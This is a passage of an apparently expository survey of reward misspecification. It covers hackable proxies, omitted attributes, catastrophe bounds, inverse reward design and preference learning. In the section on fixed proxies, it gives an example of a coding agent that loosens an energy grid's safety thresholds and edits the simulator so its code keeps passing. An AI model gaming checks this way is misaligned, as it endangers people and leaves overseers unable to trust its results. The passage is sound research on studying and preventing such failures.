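| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which reverses the true order. The two-room proxy never reverses the true order. It leaves out only one room, so a plan that cleans more rooms in total always cleans at least as many of the rewarded ones.

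Getting the weights wrong can have the same effect as leaving a room out. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each room, but the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. This proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone even though they are truly worth only 2.5.

The two-room proxy passes only because the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. Suppose the robot can also choose at random each day. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, has a value of 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the two rewards now rank these two options in opposite orders.

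Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stationary policies, which choose actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them values every policy equally or both rank all policies identically. The proof relies on expected visits, as Abel and colleagues' procedure does. If each policy is a point on a map of expected visits, each reward is like a tilted plane laid over the map, and the plane's height at a point is that policy's value. When two planes tilt in different directions, some small step goes up one and down the other. Because policies can choose actions at random, they fill a solid region of the map, so there is always a policy at the end of such a step. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that score within some margin of the best under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic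 policies, because these sets also contain solid regions.

The result changes for a finite set of policies because there are gaps between its points. For any true objective, and any finite set in which at least two policies differ in their expected visits, there is an unhackable proxy that neither values all the policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the true objective does. This covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. The designer can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently tie. However, there may be little room for simplification. In an environment with two states and two actions, rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four deterministic policies. In each of those 12, the designer can tie only one pair of policies without making all four equal.

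Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" because it counts any pair of policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, even if training would never reach those policies. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable under this definition because it gives no credit for solving climate change, though no robot will discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. They suggest counting a reversal only when the policies' true values differ by more than some ε, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to reach the policies involved. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee that hacking will occur.

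Whether a proxy is hackable does not determine how much regret it causes. If two styles of repair are truly worth 0.505 and 0.495 a step and the proxy swaps these numbers, the proxy is hackable, but the regret is only 1 on the scale of 100. The two-room proxy is unhackable among all-or-nothing policies, yet the robot can earn the maximum proxy reward while leaving the kitchen dirty, which loses a third of the available value. A designer who cares about results should therefore treat hackability as a warning and judge the proxy by its regret.

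### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Leaving something out of a proxy can do much more damage than weighting it wrongly. Suppose the coding assistant has 100 hours to divide between making a program correct and making it readable, and the program's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. An equal split gives a value of 50. If the proxy puts 60% of the weight on correctness, the assistant spends 60 hours on correctness and 40 on readability, which gives a value of about 49. If the proxy omits readability, the assistant spends all 100 hours on correctness, and the value is 0.

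Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study omissions like this one. They describe the world by L attributes, such as correctness and readability, and make the following assumptions:

- The designer's utility rises continuously with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses more of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.
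- The AI gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps rising without limit if there is no maximum.

Whatever path the AI takes, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. This happens even if the AI does not favour low values of those attributes. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The AI could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it could not already have been at its maximum.

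Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. The best possible utility is 20, with 5 units of each attribute. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising the proxy ends with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a utility of 14.1. Utility may rise towards 20 before it falls, so early results can make the proxy look sound.

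Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the damage has no limit. Their condition concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least a given level of utility, ignoring the attributes' lowest values. For every level of utility, this set must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. If so, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute can eventually push utility down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a rewarded attribute is worth less, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before.

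One of two proposed remedies is to make the AI hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is the designer's own utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in the designer's utility. But the AI must then avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is to let the designer intervene at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off. With this remedy alone, the best guaranteed gain is zero, which the designer gets by switching the AI off immediately. Otherwise, the AI could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain under the proxy before the designer can react. The guarantee improves if the AI lowers omitted attributes only to raise the proxy, because the designer can then reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the recommendation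 example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, when they stand at 2. Once they reach 6 and diversity and well-being have fallen to 3, the latter two add twice as much per unit, and the designer should switch to them. Each step raises true utility as long as the AI changes the world slowly compared with how fast the designer reacts. If the designer combines the remedies, so that each proxy includes the attributes that add the most and least utility per unit and the AI holds all the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

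### When maximising a proxy does harm

These results do not show that maximising a given proxy will make things worse than they are now. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) looks for conditions under which it will. His example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, with a utility of 6.64. Maximising a proxy that includes only x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of 4.25.

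Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they both start at 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't show which one is harmful. It guarantees harm only if y can fall far enough. If y could fall to −10, for instance, utility would end at about −5.7. Neth also finds the condition too demanding because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though a designer can lose a great deal under such a function.

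He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot reach any of those states, because it drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum has lower true utility than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then leaves true utility lower than it was at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from x = y = 3.

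For the coding company, Actual Balance would mean that its programs are somewhat readable now, and that no gain in test scores could make up for them becoming completely unreadable. To judge this, the company only has to compare today's programs with unreadable ones, so it doesn't need a precise measure of readability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, by contrast, depends on the numerical form of the utility function.

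Neth also distinguishes ideal proxy loss, which is the regret relative to the best feasible state, from actual proxy loss, which is measured against the status quo. In his example, the ideal loss is about 2.4 from either starting point, but the actual loss is 1.75 from x = y = 3 and −0.25, a gain, from x = y = 2. A designer could therefore be right to use the proxy in the second case, and also right to give up as much as 2.4 units of utility to learn and maximise the true objective instead.

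His argument concerns the end point of optimisation, not its speed, so a designer who stops early may keep the initial gains. Stopping at the right time requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, which is hard when effects are delayed or have other causes. Neth makes a similar objection to replacing the proxy as conditions change. The designer would have to measure the features and their effects on utility, but chose a proxy because these were hard to measure.

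### When a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe

A proxy can go wrong by omitting an attribute, and a designer who notices the omission can correct it. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that a sufficiently capable AI will find failures faster than anyone can list them in advance. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing. Both changes raise the reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

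They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the best average result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true objective. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the average result when a highly capable AI maximises a reward unrelated to the true objective. The AI rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal, and the result is usually far worse than the first baseline.

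Their main theorem has five important conditions:

- The reward depends only on the outcome, and not on how the AI brings it about. They call such rewards consequentialist.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the AI learns about its environment.
- The AI learns the environment fully and then follows the best policy under the proxy.
- Knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good.
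- Knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other.

Under these conditions, a proxy that avoids catastrophe must carry at least D(v, q)/p bits of information about the true objective. Here v is the safety threshold, with true rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The number q is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the results there. The number p describes the most attainable outcome, and is the average chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried. D measures how far v is from q:

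D(v, q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

D grows as good outcomes become rarer and so harder to identify. Dividing by p accounts for the need for alternatives when some good outcomes are unattainable. Suppose p, the probability that each outcome is attainable, is 1/1,000, and the designer correctly puts 100 good outcomes at the top of the proxy's ranking. There is about a 90% chance that none of them is attainable, in which case the AI takes the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, which the designer has provided no information about. A reliable proxy would need to list on the order of a thousand good outcomes.

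With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a thousand, the proxy needs at least 4,000 bits, which is easy to provide. If p is one in a billion, it needs at least 4 billion bits. A human choice between two options provides at most one bit, so that would take at least 4 billion choices, although written descriptions can carry more. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a real coding agent. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and there could be millions or billions of outcomes to list. These are informal estimates, and the claim that the requirement is prohibitive depends on them.

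The last condition is plainly false of human preferences, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike another. A second theorem therefore covers an AI that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The formula is the same, except that p now measures how attainable the most attainable group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may still be tiny if the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances. This is the weakest step in their argument. If the designer can describe one broad group of acceptable outcomes that is always attainable, such as the grid running on its existing software, p is close to 1 and the bound in the example above shrinks to a few bits.

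If the conditions hold and the designer cannot supply enough information, a more capable agent produces a worse result. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted into the grid's software, so it could do little harm. Marklund and colleagues also prove that optimising a proxy with very little information can still improve on uninformed behaviour, provided the optimisation is weak enough and the uninformed policies differ in quality. They do not give a way to find a suitable strength of optimisation.

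### Whether continuing correction avoids the theorem

In their abstract, Marklund and colleagues extend their results to any objective that modern industrial development produces. But their theorem covers a reward that the designer sets once, before the AI learns about its environment, while developers often keep collecting human judgements as a system changes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that continual updating should help, but leave open when it is enough to prevent catastrophe.

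Correction weakens the part of the argument that makes the bound so large. A designer who sets the reward in advance needs a long list of alternatives because they do not know which outcomes the AI will be able to reach. If they can see what the AI is about to do, they only have to judge the options that have come up. If the energy company reviews each change before it takes effect, it can reject the looser thresholds without having foreseen them. The proxy then depends on what the AI has learned about the environment, so the theorem's second condition fails and its lower bound no longer applies.

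This does not show that corrected systems are safe. The proxy stays fixed between corrections, and a fast enough AI could do irreversible harm in that time. The same weakness reduced Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst-case guarantee to zero. The company must also recognise bad changes, which becomes harder if the agent has altered the simulator the company relies on. Correction may also stop at deployment, when developers release a system that no longer learns. Such a system does not explicitly maximise a reward, although it might behave as if it did, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it is safe.

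The theorem therefore applies best to a highly capable AI that pursues a fixed reward for outcomes with nobody able to intervene. For a system that well-informed people correct often, it mainly shows how much depends on their continuing to do so.

### Choosing a standard

The designer still has to decide which losses to accept. They do not know exactly what the true objective is, which environment the AI will meet or what the AI favours, so each candidate reward has a range of possible losses. The designer can judge each reward by its expected loss, its worst-case loss or the probability that it leads to a severe failure. The table gives three invented rewards and counts any loss above 50 as severe.

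| | Possible losses | Expected loss | Worst loss | Probability of severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward A** | 0 in 98% of cases, 60 in 2% | 1.2 | 60 | 2% |
| **Reward B** | 10 in 90% of cases, 55 in 10% | 14.5 | 55 | 10% |
| **Reward C** | 5 in 99.9% of cases, 1,000 in 0.1% | 6.0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Reward A has the lowest expected loss, B the smallest worst loss and C the lowest probability of severe failure.

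Expected loss ignores how the losses are spread. A guaranteed loss of 1.2 would count the same as Reward A, even if the company could absorb that small loss every time but would go bankrupt after a loss of 60. Expected loss also requires a probability for each possible true objective, and an error in those probabilities can change which reward looks best. Marklund and colleagues also define "catastrophe" by an average, so a system that usually performs well can fall below their threshold because of a few terrible outcomes, and a system above it can still occasionally fail badly.

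Worst-case loss doesn't account for how likely each loss is or how much good the AI does the rest of the time. It favours Reward B over Reward A because B loses 5 fewer units in the worst case, even though B does worse in almost every case. Taken to its limit, it leads to switching the AI off immediately, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Worst-case loss also covers only the cases the designer has included. The regret bound of 2e/(1 − γ), for example, is a worst-case guarantee only for true objectives within e of the proxy.

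The probability of severe failure doesn't count losses below the threshold or measure how far losses exceed it. Reward C would score just as well if its rare loss were a million. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. If severe meant a loss above 60, Rewards A and B would both have a probability of zero. A low probability per case can still make at least one severe failure nearly certain across many cases. If 10,000 customers use assistants trained on Reward C and their risks are independent, the company should expect about ten severe failures.

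A designer can combine the standards, for example by choosing the reward with the lowest expected loss among those with at most a 1% probability of severe failure. This rule selects Reward C, which has a lower risk of severe failure than Reward A but an expected loss 4.8 units higher. If the designer also rules out any loss above 100, none of the three rewards qualifies, and the designer has to find a better reward, limit what the AI can do, or leave it switched off.

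## Working out what the designer wants from incomplete evidence

To estimate these losses, a designer needs evidence about the true objective. The coding company already has the reward it wrote, the repairs its senior programmers made by hand, and its customers' choices between pairs of programs. To use this evidence, the company needs a model of how a person with a given objective would write a reward, make a repair or compare two programs. It can then work backwards from what people did to what they probably wanted.

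### A written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and adjusts it until the AI behaves well in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an AI should therefore treat the reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made in a particular context, and not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She writes the reward with only grass and dirt in mind, so it has no penalty for lava, and the robot drives into lava when it later encounters some.

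Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true objective. For a true objective w, the likelihood of a proxy is

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × V_w(proxy)),

where V_w(proxy) is the value, by w, of what the robot does in the training environment when it follows the proxy. The number β describes how well the designer chooses. At zero, every proxy is equally likely. At a high value, the designer almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each objective in light of the proxy. The robot multiplies each objective's prior probability by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

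In a small example with invented numbers, Alice's training map has a short route over grass and a longer one over dirt. On the new map, the short route crosses lava and the longer one goes around it. Three objectives are equally likely at the start.

| | Dirt route compared with grass route (training map) | Value of crossing lava (new map) | Value of going round (new map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: dislikes grass, lava is harmless** | 2 better | 10 | 8 |
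| **B: dislikes grass, lava is ruinous** | 2 better | −90 | 8 |
| **C: doesn't mind grass, lava is harmless** | 2 worse | 10 | 8 |

Alice can write four proxies, which penalise grass, lava, both or neither. She writes the one that penalises only grass. The training map has no lava, so the two proxies that penalise grass send the robot over dirt, and the other two send it over grass. With β = 1, the likelihood of her proxy is e²/(2e² + 2) ≈ 0.44 under both A and B, and about 0.06 under C. The posterior probabilities of A, B and C are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

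The proxy is strong evidence that Alice dislikes grass but no evidence about lava. Adding a lava penalty would have changed nothing on the training map, so A and B remain equally likely even though the proxy matches A exactly.

A robot that followed the proxy literally would cross the lava. A robot that uses the posterior goes round, because crossing has an expected value of about −37. If the prior had made B so unlikely that its posterior probability was only 1%, crossing would have an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9, and a robot that maximised expected value would cross.

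Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule. The robot draws a sample of objectives from the posterior and takes the route whose worst result across the sample is best. If the sample includes B, crossing scores −90 at worst, so the robot goes round. However, a sample of 100 objectives misses one with a 1% probability about 37% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route. The sample then needs at least one objective that penalises each dangerous terrain, but this can be a different objective for each terrain.

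Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, which can change the robot's choice. Suppose route 1 is better than route 2 by 5 under one objective and worse by 1 under another. With route 2 as the baseline, route 2 always scores 0 and route 1 scores −1 at worst, so the robot takes route 2. With route 1 as the baseline, route 1 always scores 0 and route 2 scores −5 at worst, so the robot takes route 1. In the trials, the best baseline was the robot's average behaviour in training, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

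Calculating the likelihood exactly takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out what it would have done under every proxy that Alice could have written. One shortcut is to find the behaviour her proxy produces in training and treat it as if she had demonstrated it β times. A more skilled designer's proxy counts as more demonstrations.

### Tests on maps with lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava.

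In the simpler tests, the robot had a separate signal for each kind of terrain. One test reproduced Alice's oversight. In another, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on the test maps lava produced readings like the target's on one sensor and like grass's on the other. In both tests, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally.

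A harder version replaced the terrain signals with 50 raw measurements for each cell. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. When the designer fitted this reward directly to measurements of the three familiar terrains, the method still kept the robot away from most of the lava. When the designer instead trained a classifier to label each cell as one of those terrains and rewarded the labels, every method did much worse. The classifier could label lava as the target, and the robot then planned with that label. A designer who wants an AI to be cautious about unfamiliar cases should therefore avoid forcing every case into a familiar category before scoring it.

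Inverse reward design has other limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as dangers such as lava. The list of candidate objectives must include something close to the true one, and the model of the designer does not allow for systematic mistakes. The likelihood also assumes that the AI does what the proxy rewards. If the coding company penalises code changes only to offset its assistant's bias, inverse reward design would underestimate the size of the changes the company wants. The company therefore has to estimate the AI's own preferences separately.

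### Choosing what to ask

A reward that a designer has finished adjusting shows only which behaviour she thinks is best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a reward for a flight-booking assistant. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a 6-dollar flight with a stopover. She then adds a penalty for stopovers, the assistant picks the 7-dollar direct flight she wanted, and she stops adjusting the reward. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later buys one because it is cheaper.

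Inverse reward design cannot recover the missing penalty from the designer's final reward. The assistant can learn it by offering her two rewards that both ignore stopovers, one leading to a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other to an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but choosing the daytime flight shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than 2 dollars to her.

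Several small questions can reveal more than a single large one. If the designer picks the best of four rewards, there are four possible answers. If she compares them two at a time, her answers can reveal the whole ranking, which has 24 possibilities.

The assistant picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | objective).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew her objective. Subtracting it keeps the assistant from favouring questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice has no clear view. If two routes are equally good under every objective, she chooses between them at random, and her answer gives the assistant no information about her objective.

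If Alice answers without error in the lava example, asking her whether the robot should cross lava has an expected information gain of almost 1 bit, because the robot's posterior is split 47% to 53% on the answer. Asking whether she minds grass has an expected gain of only about 0.34 bits, because the posterior already gives one answer a probability of 94%.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the idea with simulated designers on two tasks: choosing between 100 flights described by 20 features, and moving a robot around a grid with 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. They measured regret in 100 new environments after each of 20 questions. Even randomly chosen small questions gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, although larger questions did better at first. Choosing questions for their information gain reduced regret further. In another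 version, the designer adjusted one or a few of the reward's weights while the software fixed the rest. This worked well even with one weight at a time.

In one test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the software assumed that each feature contributed separately. It became confident in its answer but still had high regret. When the software allowed for combinations, it could learn them from questions about simple rewards. The software's confidence is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right, because that confidence comes from comparing only the objectives on its list.

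Real designers may find these questions harder than simulated designers do. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. For example, asking about lava is useful, but somebody must first think to include lava in that environment.

### Designing for one environment at a time

Designers often find that a change to the reward fixes one case and breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets them write a separate reward for each environment. It treats each reward as evidence about a single true objective, using the likelihood from inverse reward design. If the rewards are independent evidence, their likelihoods multiply.

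Suppose Alice also writes a reward for a map with lava, and it sends the robot around the lava. Under B, she would almost certainly choose this reward. Under A and C, going around is worse by 2, so she would choose it only about 12% of the time. The probability of B therefore rises from 47% to 88%, and Alice didn't need to find a single reward that works on both maps.

Ratner and colleagues ran two studies with people recruited online. In one, 30 people set rewards for five grid maps, and in the other, 60 people set them for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a table and a vase. Each person designed rewards both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. On average, separate design took 51.4% less time, and the resulting rewards led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Some of that advantage could have come from treating the rewards as evidence of what the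 designer wanted, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. Separate design still led to lower regret.

In further studies, separate design did better than joint design when each map had three or four of the five kinds of terrain. The two did about equally well when each map had only two kinds, which made the trade-offs easy with either method, or all five, which made each map as complicated as the whole task. Separate design saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although its regret stayed lower.

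Designing rewards was harder on maps where few rewards would produce the desired path, but these maps led to lower regret because a reward that works on one of them rules out more alternatives. In all these studies, participants saw the path they were supposed to produce. Real designers also have to decide what the path should be, so they may save less.

### How many comparisons are enough

Companies that train language models often ask people to compare two outputs, because it is easier to say which of two programs is better than to write a formula for good programs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) draws on work by Pukdee and colleagues, who found that the amount of data needed to learn a reward depends on two properties of the comparisons. The first is the margin, which is how much better the preferred option is. When the margin is larger, the learned reward can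 be less accurate and still rank the options correctly. The second is connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link the options. If customers compare booking systems only with each other, and games only with each other, the company cannot tell whether its best game is better than its worst booking system, however many comparisons it collects.

Expert judgements are expensive, so a company may want to add cheaper ones. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) prove that cheap feedback that meets certain conditions can reduce the amount of expert data needed, and they explain how to adapt a language model to benefit from this. They have in mind fields such as medicine, education and law, where expert data is available but limited.

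Feedback from inexperienced testers can greatly reduce the number of comparisons an expert has to make, if that feedback has the right structure. Suppose the testers can sort 1,000 programs into 10 groups, each containing programs of equal quality, but don't know which groups are better. An expert needs at least 22 comparisons to guarantee a ranking of the groups, but more than 8,500 to guarantee a ranking of all the programs individually. If the testers put readable and unreadable programs in the same group, the expert's ranking of the groups will be wrong for some programs, and more feedback of the same kind from the testers will not correct it.

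### What more data cannot settle

Some uncertainty remains however much behaviour the designer observes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the problem of inferring a reward from someone's behaviour. They consider three common models of how behaviour depends on reward:

- An optimal person always takes a best action.
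- A Boltzmann-rational person takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value), where the value includes later rewards.
- A maximum causal entropy person balances reward against a preference for keeping their actions random.

Suppose a programmer can fix a fault, report it or ignore it, and these options are worth either 3, 2 and 0 or 3, 0 and 2. An optimal programmer fixes every fault in both cases, so their behaviour does not show what an assistant should do when it cannot fix one. A Boltzmann-rational programmer with β = 1 reports about 26% of faults and ignores about 4% in the first case, and these percentages are swapped in the second. An imperfect demonstrator can therefore reveal more than a perfect one, provided their mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

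Skalse and Abate prove that this holds in general. With unlimited data from a person who behaves as the model assumes, either of the two random models lets us infer how the true objective ranks every policy in the environment where the behaviour took place. The optimal model identifies the best policies but usually not how the others rank, and it identifies the best policies only if the person takes all the best actions, not just one.

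Two different rewards can still fit the same behaviour but disagree in other situations. Suppose a software release succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 whatever happens has the same expected value as a reward of 101 for success and −99 for failure, so no behaviour can distinguish them. If the chance of success changes to 51%, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 3. An assistant choosing between this release and an alternative worth 2 would pick the alternative under the first reward and the release under the second. With values more extreme than 101 and −99, even a tiny change in probability can make the gap between the two averages arbitrarily large.

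The discount factor leads to a similar problem. A designer can attach a number to each state and adjust the reward for each step by adding the next state's number, multiplied by the discount factor, and subtracting the current state's number. Over a whole path, these adjustments cancel except for the starting state's number, so they do not change which behaviour is best. But they cancel only if the designer uses the right discount factor. If the designer uses 0.90 when the true factor is 0.91, a state whose number is 1,000 leaves a penalty of 10 each time the AI enters it.

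Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically. A small distance guarantees low regret relative to the range of possible returns. They prove that the distance can reach the maximum of 1 when a reward learned in one environment is used in another with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor, however small the difference.

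### When the model of human choice is wrong

These results assume that the designer knows how people choose. Skalse and Abate also work out which mistakes in that assumption are harmless. If the designer uses one of the two random models, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true objective exactly when people behave as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true objective. The table shows what this means when the designer wants the ranking of policies to be exactly right.

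| Assumed model | Mistakes about people that leave the ranking intact |
|---|---|
| **Optimal** | None |
| **Boltzmann-rational** | A wrong value of β |
| **Maximum causal entropy** | A wrong weight on randomness |

The requirement is looser if the designer only needs the best policy. The Boltzmann-rational model still finds it, whatever pattern people's mistakes follow, if they take every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. A company can check these conditions more easily than an exact formula, for instance by asking experts to review the most common choice in a sample of cases.

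Mistakes about the discount factor or about how actions lead to outcomes are much more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that even an arbitrarily small mistake of either kind can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. Behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, whereas standard models assume a constant rate.

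The same paper shows that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward under any continuous model of choice. The simplest case is a person who chooses one option 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%. A few more observations could reverse the apparent preference. This mistake does little harm, because the person values the two options almost equally, but the error is large under the distance measure, which scales each reward to the same size.

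These are all worst-case results, and the typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of people led to smaller errors. They also suggest restricting the possible rewards, which would help in the release example if the designer knew that rewards could not be as extreme as 101 and −99. The restriction is safe only if it does not exclude the true objective.

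A designer cannot reliably learn both the reward and the model of how people choose from the same behaviour. If a customer always picks the cheaper program, they may want to save money and choose well, or want to spend money and choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that looking for the simplest joint explanation does not rule out unsatisfactory explanations of this kind. The designer needs other evidence, such as choices where everybody agrees on the right answer.

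Limited attention causes a related mistake. Suppose a customer buys an $8 flight without scrolling down to an otherwise identical $6 one. A model that assumes they saw both will infer that something about the first flight is worth $2 to them. Even if the model correctly describes how they compare flights, it can infer the wrong reward because it has the wrong list of flights. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors about which options a person was choosing between, and found that some are harmless while others are catastrophic.

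### People who are still learning

People's choices may also change because they are still finding out what they like. The main example in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is a viewer who tries several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers. A recommendation system that gives the early choices full weight will misread the viewer's tastes.

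One model assumes only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. If the person faces the same options each time, the system can predict that the most recent choice is the best one. Its total loss over T choices is then at most 1 more than the person's. If the person loses 100 units over 10,000 choices, the system loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

However, no system is guaranteed to learn how much the person values the other options. Someone who quickly settles on thrillers has low regret whether they find comedies almost as good or can't stand them. Their choices look the same either way, so the system cannot know what to suggest when there are no thrillers left.

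The other model assumes that the person chooses Boltzmann-rationally according to their current estimates, and that these estimates approach the truth over time. The system can then estimate the values themselves from how often the person chooses each option, and the average error shrinks as choices accumulate. This requires a known β. It also requires a fixed reference level, because adding the same amount to every option's value leaves the choices unchanged. The coding company could apply this to new customers, but only if it has reason to think their later choices still vary.

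### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from values, norms and reasons that a ranking leaves out, and what they choose in one context may be a poor guide to what they want in another. They may also have no complete ranking, because some values are hard to compare. The paper proposes that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role and agreed by the people it affects. For example, a customer may prefer the cheapest booking system even if blind passengers cannot use it, but a good professional standard would require an AI assistant building it to make it accessible.

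The best reply is that a standard is also an objective that nobody can fully write down. The company would have a written code of practice, some cases that experienced people have judged, and disagreements about the rest. It could still use inverse reward design, chosen questions and models of human judgement to infer what the standard requires in a new case. The designer's true objective may be for the assistant to meet the standard, whatever an individual customer would choose.

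This reply supports the methods, but accepting it means conceding that the company should ask different questions. People may answer "Would a careful maintainer accept this change?" differently from "Which of these do you prefer?" The reply also does not solve the problem of values that are hard to compare. Someone forced to choose between privacy and speed will give an answer even if they have no settled view, and the software will treat that answer as a ranking. The company can reduce this error by accepting "neither is better" as an answer and by keeping several candidate objectives instead of averaging them into one. It still has to decide whose judgements set the standard, because no method of inference can settle that.

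### Recording, asking and stopping

The company should keep each piece of evidence with its context. For a written reward, this means the environments the designer had in mind, the alternatives they rejected, and any term they added only to correct the AI's tendencies. For a choice, it means which options the person saw, what they thought each would lead to, and how experienced they were. Without these records, the company cannot tell whether the evidence reflects a preference, an oversight, or an early experiment.

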